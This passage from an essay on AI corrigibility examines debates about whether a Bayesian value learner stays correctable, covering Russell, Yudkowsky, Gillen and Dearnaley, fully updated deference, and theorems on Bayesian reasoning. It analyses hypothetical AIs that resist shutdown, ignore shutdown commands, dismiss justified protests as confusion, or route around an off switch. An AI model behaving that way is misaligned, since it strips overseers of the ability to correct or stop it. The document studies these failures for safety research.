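In an exchange that Alexander published with his essay, Russell replied to Yudkowsky that a learner with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing while it had more to learn. It could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave every better goal a probability of zero. Russell also applied the off-switch theorem to the option of staying switched on to learn. People have no reason to mind if staying on is guaranteed to be harmless. But if it might do harm, for example because the machine is blocking a railway line, the machine can't be sure that people would allow it, so it should ask.

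Russell then considered a prior that left out people's exact values but included values 0.1% different. If the AI maximised those values, people would still get at least 99.9% of what was possible, which is probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky answered that a learner stops investigating when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well before the learner is certain. He also thinks that any learning rule anyone now knows how to state would end up far from human values.

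Alexander says the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that cannot be corrected. Russell's 0.1% does not settle this, because the figure is for how much people lose, and a small error in a program can cause a large loss. In Carey's example, the programmers got one sign wrong, and their machine scored a loss of 50 as a gain of 54.

The two also disagreed about how much progress value learning represents. Alexander had complained that it only moves the problem up a level, since somebody must still write the rule for inferring values correctly. Russell compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing an algorithm is real progress over guessing the digits. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. A perfect rule would produce an AI that people could trust to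 act alone, but with an imperfect one, the AI would not let them correct the rule.

Ivan Vendrov, another defender of value uncertainty, distinguishes two cases. If the AI's hypotheses leave out people's true values, it needs a better prior. If they include the true values, the question is whether the AI is right that shutdown would be bad for people. In the valley example, if the town does want a forest, it gets a result worth 95 instead of 70 by leaving the AI on. If the AI is wrong about shutdown, it has made a kind of mistake that more capable AIs should make less often. But what counts as a mistake depends partly on the AI's own rule for inferring values, so if that rule is bad, greater capability would help the AI reach the wrong answer sooner.

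Christiano also traces the problem to the prior and the model of people, but he thinks the objection still matters. Many researchers expect that designers will get the prior wrong, or that human values can't be identified from the available data. They had hoped that corrigibility would let them avoid writing a procedure that gives the right answer in the limit of infinite data, which Christiano regards as the hard part. Fully updated deference shows that uncertainty about values does not remove the need for such a procedure.

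Christiano is still less alarmed than Yudkowsky about what a realistic learner would do. He thinks uncertainty about human values is very unlikely to lead an AI to murder everyone, because people so obviously object to that. By his account, Russell hopes that cognitive science can keep up with AI, so that the current best guess about human values is always good enough to act on. Christiano finds this mostly plausible for a short period, or if AI does much of the cognitive science.

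### Gillen and Dearnaley

The same disagreement came up in December 2025 between Dearnaley and Jeremy Gillen, whose essay *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* criticises the hope that repeated testing and fixing will produce a corrigible AI. Gillen compares it to building a cargo ship that engineers can test only on a lake, although it must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The lake tests will reveal leaks and poor handling but not what a storm does to a rusted bolt, so the engineers need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. The storm stands for an AI that has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about what it is doing.

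Gillen's examples of hidden faults come from human psychology. Someone may want something so far out of reach that they never think about it until it becomes possible. Someone else may seek the approval of an imagined mentor, but only on questions where they think the mentor knows more. That person behaves well for years, then learns enough that the mentor no longer matters. This is fully updated deference on a small scale, and no test in the early years would reveal it. Developers could make things worse by training away each fault they see, since this may hide the symptom and leave the cause. Gillen therefore holds that designers must get correctability right in advance, in a form that survives mistakes elsewhere in the design.

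Dearnaley replied in the comments that a value learner already has this property. If someone told it never to do something again, it would revise its model of what people like, while allowing for the chance that the speaker was drunk or upset about something else. Gillen answered that this was corrigible behaviour from a mechanism that "stops being corrigible after some number of updates". Dearnaley called that "simply untrue". He argued that an equal amount of contrary evidence will bring a belief back down, however much evidence has pushed it up, and that people who saw the sun fail to rise in the east would soon change their minds. About 30 bits of contrary evidence, a one-in-a-billion coincidence, should make a good Bayesian suspect that it is missing a hypothesis and look for new ones. A reasoner that didn't would be worse than people at Bayesian reasoning, and people could hopefully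 outwit it.

Gillen said this missed the point and referred Dearnaley to the problem of fully updated deference. Dearnaley thinks that problem is impossible to solve, because a solution would require a rational agent to let people change their minds forever without concluding that they are confused. He accepts that a capable learner would eventually treat people only as a source of data, and would defer to them after that only out of politeness. But he says it would stay corrigible as long as people corrected it "with good reason". Gillen then ended the discussion, objecting to how Dearnaley used definitions and kept editing earlier replies.

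Dearnaley and Gillen both expect a Bayesian value learner to stop deferring at some point. Dearnaley thinks that by then it will understand human values at least as well as people could teach them by correcting it. Gillen wants protection in case it doesn't. Dearnaley's position therefore depends on whether evidence would still correct a learner that was both confident and wrong.

### The martingale property

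Dearnaley supports his view with the fact that Bayesian beliefs form a martingale. This means that the expected change in a belief is zero, as *But… Why would p(doom) move like Brownian motion* explains. A reasoner that expected new evidence to raise its belief on average should have raised it already. Dearnaley infers that even a very high belief has a 50% chance of falling at the next update. That doesn't follow, because a likely small rise can balance an unlikely large fall.

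Suppose the AI in the valley is 99% sure that the town wants a forest. A survey will favour trees with probability 0.9 if the town does want a forest and 0.5 if it doesn't. The AI's probability of a favourable result is

0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.896

A favourable result would raise its belief to 99.4%, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 95.2%. The expected change is 0.896 × 0.44 − 0.104 × 3.81, or zero to within rounding, even though the belief rises about 90% of the time.

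The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the property also means nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. The AI with 1% of doubt remaining should therefore see at most a 2% chance of that doubt ever reaching 50%. If its doubt were one in a billion, the chance would be at most two in a billion. When such an AI decides whether to keep its off switch, it gives almost no weight to the possibility that it will later be glad to have kept it.

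A Bayesian also becomes more certain on average as it learns, so the uncertainty that makes it defer tends to shrink, as Gillen said. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns this average increase in certainty into a statistical test of whether someone is updating rationally.

The learner calculates all these probabilities from its own model. If that model is wrong, someone who knows the truth would predict different evidence, and the learner could grow steadily more confident in something false. Growing confidence does not by itself reveal the error, since a learner that is right will usually grow more confident too. *Divisible Updating*, an economics paper, lists convergence among the properties of Bayesian beliefs, but requires a correctly specified model for consistency, which means convergence on the truth.

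Dearnaley's claim that a Bayesian never stops being correctable does not depend on the 50% figure. It can hold if the learner gives the right hypothesis some prior probability, or can think of it later, and if the learner would recognize strong contrary evidence when it came.

### Would a protest surprise the learner?

Thirty bits of evidence is a likelihood ratio of 2³⁰, or about a billion to one. How much of this a protest provides depends on the learner's model of people. Suppose the model predicts that people protest 90% of the time against a plan that is bad for them and 0.1% of the time against a plan that is good for them. A single protest then multiplies the odds that the plan is bad by 900, which is almost 10 bits, and three independent protests provide about 29.

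Now suppose the learner expects people to panic at any large change and to protest against good plans 80% of the time. Each protest then multiplies the odds by only 1.125, or 0.17 bits, so it would take about 177 independent protests to reach 30 bits. Real protests are seldom independent, and if the learner attributes them all to the same panic, the later ones will add almost no evidence. If it expects protests to be equally likely whether a plan is good or bad, no number of them will change the odds.

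Dearnaley's proposal that surprise should prompt new hypotheses has the same weakness. Data signal a missing hypothesis only if they are much less probable than the learner's model would lead it to expect. Low probability alone is not enough, because any exact sequence of thirty coin tosses has a probability of about one in a billion, even when the coin is fair. If the model predicts protests 80% of the time and people protest 80% of the time, the learner has no reason to look for a new hypothesis.

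The learner that assumed Ana tends to pick the worse drink is an extreme case. Once it concludes that she wants coffee, it predicts that she will choose tea 73% of the time. She does choose tea that often if she actually prefers it by one unit. The learner therefore predicts her choices as well as one with the right model would, so observing more of them would not correct its mistake.

Carey describes a similar failure in a method designed to detect bad models. The machine first follows orders and checks whether it can predict them. If it can, it starts acting on its own judgement. In Carey's example, the machine mistakes two actions, one better than the other, for a single action. The person always orders the better one, so the machine scores its predictions as perfect. It then stops following orders and performs the worse one every time. If the better action were shutting down, the machine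 could ignore shutdown commands indefinitely.

Gleave gives an everyday example in a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, in which an AI is convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person begs for chocolate, the AI decides that they are biased against admitting to such a plain taste. Another commenter argues that human error does little damage if the AI knows exactly how people err, and that the serious danger is a wrong model of people or a prior that leaves out their values.

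Dearnaley gives a partial answer, imagining an AI that talks to the frightened people and finds that they don't seem confused. A theory that people are panicking should predict more than the protest itself. It might predict that they will calm down once they understand the plan, or that those who have studied it longest will object least. A learner that checked these predictions could discover that its theory was wrong. But it couldn't test a theory loose enough to explain every response as a mistake.

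Dearnaley's condition that people correct the AI "with good reason" has a related problem, because the AI uses its model of people to decide which reasons are good. A learner with a sound model can tell a justified protest from a confused one, but the condition does not protect people from a learner that mistakes justified protests for confusion, which is the kind they most need to correct.

### Deference without uncertainty

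Some researchers have looked for ways to keep an AI deferring after it has finished learning. In *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), Hudson starts from the problem that a half-learned goal often gives an AI a reason to resist further training, and proposes constructing goals that accept updates. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi puts deference in a separate part of the utility function, so that it doesn't have to depend on doubt about human values. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for an AI with incomplete preferences, which would be neutral between running for a shorter and a longer time and would not need to be uncertain about its goal.

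These proposals address the part of the problem that Bayesian learning leaves open. But they still have to avoid the failure of Carey's compensating rewards, where the faulty machine went around the switch because doing so gave it a slight benefit.

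## Whether superhuman science requires good Bayesian reasoning

Dearnaley's optimism also depends on the claim that an AI able to do dangerous research would have to be a good Bayesian reasoner. People who discuss this requirement often run together three claims:

- **Explicit use:** the AI must store priors and likelihoods and apply Bayes's rule to them.
- **Approximate match:** its conclusions must come close to those of Bayes's rule, whatever process produces them.
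- **Every domain:** they must come close in every subject the AI deals with, including psychology and human values.

The argument for optimism does not require a system to use Bayesian reasoning explicitly. But it is not enough for the system's reasoning to approximately match Bayesian reasoning in physics and chemistry, because a value learner has to reason well about people.

A reasoner can match Bayes's rule without using it. Chauvin (2021), in *Euclidean Properties of Bayesian Updating*, describes a woman who thinks about the risk of a flood only in words. She calls the risk "small", changes that to "some risk" after a month of heavy rain, returns to "small" after half a dry year, and calls the risk "real" when a downpour almost reaches the house. If her three phrases stand for probabilities of 1%, 3% and 8%, and heavy rain is about three times as likely when the house is going to flood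 as when it isn't, all her changes of mind match Bayes's rule. Chauvin contrasts her with a man who calls the risk high after any rainy month and low after any dry one. A second rainy month doesn't change his belief, but it would raise a Bayesian's estimate further, so he isn't Bayesian whatever probabilities his words stand for.

Chauvin calls the woman a Virtual Bayesian and proves which learning rules qualify. Apart from some technical conditions, the order of the evidence must not matter, different starting beliefs must lead to different final ones, and repeating the same evidence must never bring back an earlier belief. A reasoner with a finite number of possible beliefs breaks the last condition, because it eventually runs out of new ones. Every physical computer has a finite number of states, so no real machine matches Bayes's rule exactly, and the dispute is about how close it has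 to come. Matching the rule also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the woman would still be a Virtual Bayesian if she were badly wrong about how rain relates to floods on her street.

### The argument from the scientific method

In *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, Dearnaley starts from the tasks of a researcher, who must weigh rival hypotheses, invent new ones, and find experiments that distinguish between them and cost less than the answer is worth. The researcher has to estimate an experiment's cost before knowing which hypothesis is right, so the estimate depends on how probable each hypothesis is.

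Suppose an AI chemist thinks a new compound is 95% likely to be stable and 5% likely to be explosive. Heating a kilogram would show which it is, with a loss of 1 if the compound is stable and 1,000 if it explodes. The expected loss is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1,000, or about 51, so the test looks worthwhile if the answer is worth 100. Heating a milligram would give the same answer with a loss of only 1 either way. Weighing the compound again would lose even less, but the chemist would learn nothing if both hypotheses predict the same weight.

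The 5% was only an informed guess, so Dearnaley wants the AI to start from a range of reasonable priors, update all of them, and judge a risky plan by the ones that make it look worst. If the probability of an explosion could reasonably be as high as 20%, the kilogram test has an expected cost of about 201 and the chemist should not run it. Standard Bayesian decision-making would instead average the range into a single probability and act on that. Dearnaley therefore requires approximately Bayesian updating, combined with a more cautious way of acting on the results.

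His argument supports an approximate match. He also expects some explicit use, because in 2023 he knew of no way to get all these abilities from a neural network alone. He suspected that an AI scientist would need equations, programs and statistical tools for its slower, more deliberate thinking, as human scientists do. His argument doesn't depend on this engineering forecast.

The step from what science involves to what one AI must be able to do is less secure. Human scientists often cling to their own theories, but a field can still make progress because their rivals test those theories. A large group of AIs might do good science in the same way, with some proposing ideas and others attacking them. The group's conclusions could then be close to Bayesian even if no single member was good at weighing evidence, so the part of the system that decided what people want might not be good at it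 either.

### Checking and replacing models

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi dispute the view that science works by raising and lowering the probabilities of competing hypotheses. Gelman is a leading practitioner of Bayesian statistics, but in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2013) he and Shalizi attribute the field's successes to checking and improving models. A statistician uses Bayes's rule to fit a model, simulates data from the fitted model, and compares the simulations with the real data. If they differ systematically, the statistician builds a better model. This procedure doesn't require a probability that the model is true, and Gelman and Shalizi assume from the start that the model is false.

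Suppose a plant breeder has two theories about a cross. One predicts that 50% of the offspring will have red flowers, and the other predicts 60%. Of 100 plants, 90 turn out red. Bayes's rule then multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% theory by about 1.4 million. Yet even under that theory, the chance of getting 90 or more red plants is less than one in ten billion. Bayes's rule only ranks the theories the breeder thought of, while this simple check shows that both are wrong.

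A Bayesian can answer that the breeder should have considered every percentage from 0 to 100. A reasoner that left out no hypothesis would never need the check, which is the appeal of Solomonoff induction. Real reasoners can't list every possibility. The breeder can add "something I haven't thought of" to the list and give it a prior, but nobody can work out how probable 90 red plants would be if it were true. Bayes's rule therefore can't determine how far the result should raise that hypothesis's probability, and the breeder has to judge when to stop trusting the list.

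This weakens Dearnaley's argument less than it might seem to, because he too requires an AI scientist to invent hypotheses and to notice when it is using a model outside the range where it works. He and his critics would look for much the same abilities in a researcher, and disagree mainly about whether to call all of them Bayesian. If Gelman and Shalizi are right, an AI that does good research has shown that it can discard bad models as well as update within good ones. A value learner needs that ability when its hypotheses leave out the truth. But checking a model against data can reveal only errors that make its predictions wrong. The learner that believed Ana picks the worse drink predicted her choices correctly, so it would pass such a check.

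### Bayes-structure

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, argues that any process that forms accurate beliefs, scientific or not, must approximately match Bayesian reasoning. His argument uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Ten bits can pick out one possibility from 1,024 equally likely ones. If a mind has no information about some part of the world and later has ten bits, it must have encountered evidence in between and, at least some of the time, shifted its beliefs in the direction Bayes's rule recommends. Otherwise the information would have come from nothing, which Yudkowsky holds would break the second law of thermodynamics. When a mind gains information without any visible Bayesian reasoning, he thinks an observer should look for hidden Bayesian structure, just as they would look for a hidden battery in a wheel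 that keeps turning with no visible source of power.

The conclusion applies widely because, by Yudkowsky's account, a useful process needs only "a little Bayesian structure", however noisy or inefficient. A weathervane has enough, since it turns the right way when the wind changes. So does a researcher who ignores 99 of every 100 observations, though they would need about a hundred times as much data as a good one. That might not matter where data are plentiful. An AI that could run millions of simulated experiments a day might outdo people at engineering while wasting most of its data. It would do much worse at learning values if every observation took up somebody's time.

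A commenter on the essay objected that evolution can supply true beliefs without any inference by the creature that holds them. If animals whose brains developed the wrong beliefs died out, the survivors would be right without having weighed any evidence. Another commenter replied that natural selection has the form of Bayes's rule, with the frequency of a gene as the prior and its fitness as the likelihood. If 10% of a population carry a gene that doubles the number of their offspring, its frequency in the next generation is

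(0.1 × 2) / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) = 18%

and a hypothesis with a prior of 10% also rises to 18% after evidence that is twice as probable if it is true.

The reply defends Yudkowsky's claim by applying the inference to the species instead of the individual animal. For an AI, training could correspond to evolution. A trained system might know a lot of chemistry but be poor at learning anything new. Its knowledge would show that the training process had some Bayesian structure, but a value learner must keep learning after training, when its principals correct it or want something it has never encountered.

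### Cox, Dutch books and Wald

Several older theorems start from conditions that an ideal reasoner should meet and derive the laws of probability from them. In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox assumed that degrees of belief are real numbers and that logically equivalent statements get the same number. He also assumed that belief in "not A" depends only on belief in A, and that belief in "A and B" depends only on belief in A and on belief in B given A. Let F be the function that combines the last two. There are two ways to build up "A and B and C", and they must agree:

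F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

If F is smooth enough, a suitable change of scale turns it into ordinary multiplication. Since "A and B" means the same as "B and A", it follows that

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

and dividing both sides by P(B) gives Bayes's rule. The result is only as strong as its assumptions. Dearnaley's cautious chemist, who keeps a range of probabilities instead of a single number, breaks the first of them. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed in 1999 that the theorem can also fail when a reasoner considers only a finite number of statements, unless one adds further conditions.

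The Dutch book arguments are instead based on avoiding a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses money overall whatever happens. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, summarises two results. The first is that a bookmaker can get an agent to accept a Dutch book if and only if the agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability. The second, which is about learning, is that a bookmaker can do this if and only if the agent updates by some rule other than Bayes's.

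Suppose an AI thinks that a drug has a 50% chance of working. A trial will come out positive with probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.2 if it doesn't, so the AI should move to 80% after a positive result, but its rule is to move only to 60%. A bookmaker who knows this offers it two tickets before the trial:

- For 80 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the drug works. If the trial is negative, the bookmaker cancels the sale and returns the money.
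- For 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if the trial is positive.

Both prices are fair by the AI's own beliefs, but it loses 10 cents whatever the result of the trial. If the trial is negative, it loses the 10 cents it paid for the second ticket. If the trial is positive, it gains 10 cents on the second ticket but loses 20 cents on the first, because it now values the first ticket at only 60 cents and sells it back at that price.

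The argument assumes that the AI accepts every bet it considers fair and that the bookmaker knows the AI's rule in advance. An AI doing science would seldom face such a bookmaker, and it could refuse to trade if it saw the loss coming. The guaranteed loss may also be small, as in the example. A scientist whose confidence rose to 60% instead of 80% would be too slow to trust good results, but could still do useful work.

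Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to the conditions of research because it concerns policies, which are rules for acting on whatever one observes. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. In Thornley's version, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some prior that gives every state a positive probability. The table shows made-up scores for four ways of handling a compound that may be toxic.

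| Policy | Score if the compound is safe | Score if it is toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Always treat it as safe | 10 | 0 |
| Always treat it as toxic | 0 | 10 |
| Test it carefully and follow the result | 7 | 7 |
| Test it carelessly and follow the result | 4 | 4 |

Careful testing dominates careless testing, so no prior makes careless testing the best choice. Careful testing is best for any prior between 30% and 70% that the compound is safe. Always treating the compound as safe is best for any prior above 70%, so this policy is also undominated and satisfies the theorem, even though it ignores every test result. Careful testing also dominates the policy of a tester who scores 6.9 in both states, so no prior makes that policy best, although most laboratories would much rather employ this tester than someone who assumes that everything is safe.

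An undominated policy is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for good research. Human scientists follow dominated policies, and a superhuman AI only has to do better research than they do. It might do so by coming closer to the Bayesian ideal, but the theorem doesn't show how much closer it would need to come.

Thornley uses these results to attack the broader argument that advanced AIs will avoid dominated strategies and must therefore maximise expected utility. He argues that no theorem establishes that link. Some of the theorems people cite for it aren't about dominated strategies. The Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences, and Wald's theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete. Someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album has incomplete preferences if adding a dollar to the egg doesn't settle the choice. Thornley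 argues that such an agent can avoid exploitation by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

His objection matters more for what an AI wants than for how it reasons. A scientist who could not rank the egg and the album might still have ordinary probabilities about chemistry and update them by Bayes's rule. Cox's theorem and the Dutch book arguments constrain how beliefs fit together, and Wald's theorem compares policies by their results. The more important gap here is that none of them addresses how those beliefs or policies are produced. A giant table listing the right response to every observation would satisfy them all. They therefore give no support to the idea that an AI must use Bayesian reasoning explicitly. They support an approximate match to Bayesian reasoning only if something, such as training or competition, pushes AIs toward the ideal they describe.

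### Why exact inference is hard

Following Bayes's rule can take an infeasible amount of computation. Belief networks are diagrams of variables with a probability for each one given the variables that directly affect it. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities in them is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating these probabilities to within a fixed error of less than 0.5 is also NP-hard.

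Encoding a logic puzzle in a network shows the difficulty. Suppose 300 yes-or-no variables behave like independent fair coin tosses, and one more variable is true exactly when the tosses satisfy a long list of conditions. The probability that this last variable is true is above zero if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A method that always computed this probability quickly would therefore quickly determine whether any puzzle of this kind has a solution, despite the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of tosses.

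Unless such a method exists, no computer can closely approximate Bayes's rule on every possible problem in a reasonable time, so the claim about every domain is false if it covers arbitrary problems. It may still hold for the subjects that matter in practice, because the proofs concern the worst cases, and inference is fast in networks with a simple branching structure and in many others that people build. Any other method that gave the correct probabilities would be solving the same problems, so a reasoner can avoid the difficulty only by settling for an easier question.

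### Learning without a prior

Online learning, a branch of machine learning concerned with making predictions one after another, does settle for an easier question. The learner listens to a set of advisers and tries to do almost as well as the best of them, without asking whether any is right. In the Hedge algorithm, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, the learner starts by giving every adviser the same weight. After each round it updates the weights and then follows an adviser chosen at random in proportion to them:

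new weight = old weight × exp(−η × the adviser's loss)

where η sets the speed of learning. With N advisers, T rounds, losses between 0 and 1, and a suitable η, the learner's expected total loss exceeds that of the best adviser by at most

√(T × ln N / 2)

With 1,000 advisers and 10,000 yes-or-no predictions, this comes to about 186 extra mistakes, or less than 2% of the predictions. The guarantee holds for any sequence of events, even if the learner's prior isn't sensible and the world doesn't behave like any of the advisers' theories.

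A learner using Hedge can have a strong guarantee without believing anything about which hypothesis is true. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that Hedge's formula is Bayes's rule, with equal weights as the prior and the exponential of the loss as the likelihood. Chauvin found that some methods from game theory, including a form of reinforcement learning, are Virtual Bayesians even though they look nothing like Bayes's rule. Other methods aren't, such as averaging each new opinion into the old one with fixed weights, which makes the order of the evidence matter. So learning doesn't require a prior that anyone believes, but some successful methods treat evidence much as a Bayesian would.

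The guarantee is also relative to the best adviser. If the best of the 1,000 advisers is wrong 40% of the time, the learner may be wrong 42% of the time. If all of a value learner's advisers misunderstood people, it would be guaranteed only to do almost as well as the best of them.

### Search with a reliable checker

Some problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. A mathematician can verify each step of a proof, and an engineer can test a program against a full specification of what it should do. For these problems, an AI can propose answers and discard those that fail the check. If each proposal has a one in 10,000 chance of being right, 50,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one right answer. Even if the AI is 90% confident in every proposal and almost always wrong, its overconfidence does no harm because the checker catches its mistakes.

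Blind guessing fails when the space of answers is large. A proof of 100 steps with ten options at each step has 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions, so the AI has to learn from evidence which steps look promising. This requires a little Bayes-structure, but only enough to put the options in a useful order. A system that gave its best option a score of 0.99 when the right probability was 0.2 would search just as well as a calibrated one, provided the ranking was right.

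An AI could therefore become superhuman at mathematics, programming and any engineering it can test in simulation without being well calibrated. Dearnaley can answer that much of science has no such checker. Experiments are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, and a researcher who can't judge which ones are worth running will waste most of them. That seems right for drug trials and ecology. But an AI might not need those sciences to be dangerous, and his argument rules out only systems that can't do research reliably.

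Human values are one of the areas that lack a reliable checker. The closest substitute is people's approval, and people can approve of bad plans by mistake. A search over millions of plans would tend to find such plans, because they pass the check as easily as good ones. An AI whose strength was search could therefore be far better at engineering than at learning what its principals want.

### What general agents must know

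More recent work derives what an agent must contain from how well it performs. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that can keep making good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents what affects what in that environment.

The proof recovers the causal model by finding where the agent's decision changes. For example, a farming AI might choose between one seed that grows only in wet soil and another that grows only in dry soil. To find the probability w that a field is wet, its testers tell it that they will flood a random fraction q of the fields, which raises the probability to q + (1 − q) × w. An ideal AI switches to the wet-soil seed when this probability passes 50%, so if it switches at q = 0.375, w must be 0.2. With enough such tests on different variables,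 the testers can reconstruct the whole causal model. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than ideal, the errors in the reconstructed model grow in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its success, so it covers diagnosis and prediction but not long projects.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that act over many steps. Their agent accepts any goal made up of at most n sub-goals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The testers give it an either-or goal: make a certain action succeed at most k times in a series of attempts, or make it succeed more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one of these, which reveals which it treats as more likely.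 If P is the true probability of the action's success, testers who vary k can estimate it with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with a probability of 50%, a failure rate δ of 10% and goals with up to 100 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.075. With 10,000 sub-goals, it is at most 0.0075. For an event with a probability of only 0.1%, the limit at 100 sub-goals is 0.0047, almost five times the event's probability. An agent can therefore be very capable without knowing whether a rare event is practically impossible or several times more common than it really is. Some of the events a cautious AI most needs to understand are rare disasters. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent with only immediate goals doesn't need to have any model.

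Real agents do badly at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, so Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents like this. They trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model of the environment as long as the agent did well on average. The original theorem also assumed that the agent sees everything relevant and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026) dropped both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* and found that an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by choosing actions at random.

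These theorems make it hard to believe that a superhuman planner could know nothing about the world, but they show less about how it must reason. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem proves that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. More importantly for value learning, having a model is different from being able to revise it. In an environment that is fully visible and never changes, an agent that has learned the right probabilities has no competing hypotheses left to weigh.

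*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gets closer to Bayesian reasoning by studying agents that can't see everything and must rely on memory. The agent bets on whether an event will follow a certain series of actions. Suppose the agent sees the same thing after two different histories, but the event is 80% likely after one and 20% likely after the other. An agent that remembers both histories identically must bet the same way after both, so in one case it will win 20% of the time when it could have won 80%. An agent that does well on average must therefore remember the two histories differently, much as a Bayesian would have different posteriors after them.

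Simple bets do not force the agent to have accurate probabilities. An agent bets the same way on an event at 51% as at 99%, and Nayebi constructs pairs of environments with different probabilities in which the best bets are all the same. To measure the agent's probabilities, testers have to offer a choice between the event and lotteries with various known chances of winning. If the agent does well across K evenly spaced lotteries, with an average shortfall of δ relative to the best choices, the average squared error of the probabilities that its choices reveal is at most

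2δ + 1 / (4K²)

With ten lotteries and a shortfall of 0.1%, a typical error is at most about 0.07. Research resembles the lotteries more than the simple bets, because scientists constantly decide how much money and time an uncertain idea deserves. This partly supports Dearnaley's argument, since an AI that made such decisions well over a wide range of costs would have to act on fairly accurate probabilities, at least for the questions it was deciding.

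### From some domains to all

Nayebi's results apply only to the kinds of task on which the agent does well. If no task depends on the difference between two situations, an agent has no need to tell them apart. If an AI got excellent results in chemistry, we could infer that it had good beliefs about chemistry, but we could infer little about its beliefs about people unless its work had depended on those beliefs.

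Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that the unevenness is unavoidable for a large class of agents. If an agent is less than optimal and decides by looking only at the current state and its goal, then for any failure rate below 100%, there is some sufficiently long goal on which it does worse than that rate allows. Because no guarantee can cover every goal for these agents, Lu and colleagues instead test an agent's knowledge of only one transition at a time, such as whether clicking a button leads to the checkout page. If the agent passes goals with up to 99 parts at a failure rate of 5%, its implied probability for a transition that happens half the time is within about 0.02 of the true value. The procedure requires the true probability as an input, so testers can certify an agent only where they already know that probability, which they seldom do for human values.

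Dearnaley concedes that an AI might begin to improve itself rapidly while it was still weak at the soft sciences, which have harder statistical problems and include the question of what people want in aggregate. He relies on a value learner being motivated to fix this weakness first, and adds that the tools it needs come from statistics and computer science, where it would already be strong.

His answer works for an AI that knows it is bad at understanding people. Better statistics would help it design surveys, combine conflicting answers and avoid overconfidence. But an AI that was badly calibrated about people might also be badly calibrated about how well it understood them. It would then see no urgent need to improve, and it could succeed in chemistry without discovering the problem.

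## When beliefs about values converge, and what a wrong model of people does

Even a learner that applied Bayes's rule perfectly would converge on people's values only under certain conditions. Statisticians have studied such conditions since the 1940s, mostly for simpler problems such as estimating how often a coin lands heads. Their theorems apply to a value learner if each of its hypotheses combines a set of values with a model of people.

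### What the theorems guarantee

In 1949 the mathematician Joseph Doob proved the first general convergence result. It assumes that the truth is drawn at random from the learner's own prior, that the observations are independent and come from a single source, and that no two hypotheses predict the same data. Under these assumptions, the posterior will, with probability 1, concentrate ever more closely around the truth. The proof uses the martingale property. Beliefs that have this property and stay between 0 and 1 must eventually settle, and with unlimited data they can settle only on the truth.

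In Doob's theorem, however, "with probability 1" means probability under the learner's own prior. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, discusses the extreme case of a prior that puts all its weight on one hypothesis. The theorem still applies, but the learner will be wrong whenever any other hypothesis is true. Miller answers that a well-chosen prior makes such exceptions rare, but accepts that we can't use the theorem to tell whether a particular true hypothesis is an exception.

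A learner whose hypotheses are computer programs escapes this problem, because programs form a list that one could number. The exceptions have a total prior probability of zero, so a truth with a positive prior of its own can't be among them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use this step to show that the posterior converges on any such truth when the observations are independent. They also give the speed. With each observation, the logarithm of the odds of the truth against a rival rises on average by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them. If p is the true distribution of the data and q is the one the rival predicts, this is

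KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

where the sum runs over the possible observations x. The divergence is zero if the rival predicts exactly as well as the truth, and it is large if the rival gives a low probability to things that often happen.

When hypotheses form a continuum, such as every percentage from 0 to 100, each one may have a prior of zero. Lorraine Schwartz proved a theorem for this case in 1965, and *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) states two conditions from it. Statistical tests must be able to tell the truth from hypotheses that are not close to it, and the prior must give positive probability to the set of hypotheses within any positive KL divergence of the truth, however small. If both conditions hold for a particular truth, the posterior is guaranteed to converge on it, which is stronger than a guarantee that covers only most of the truths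 the learner thought likely.

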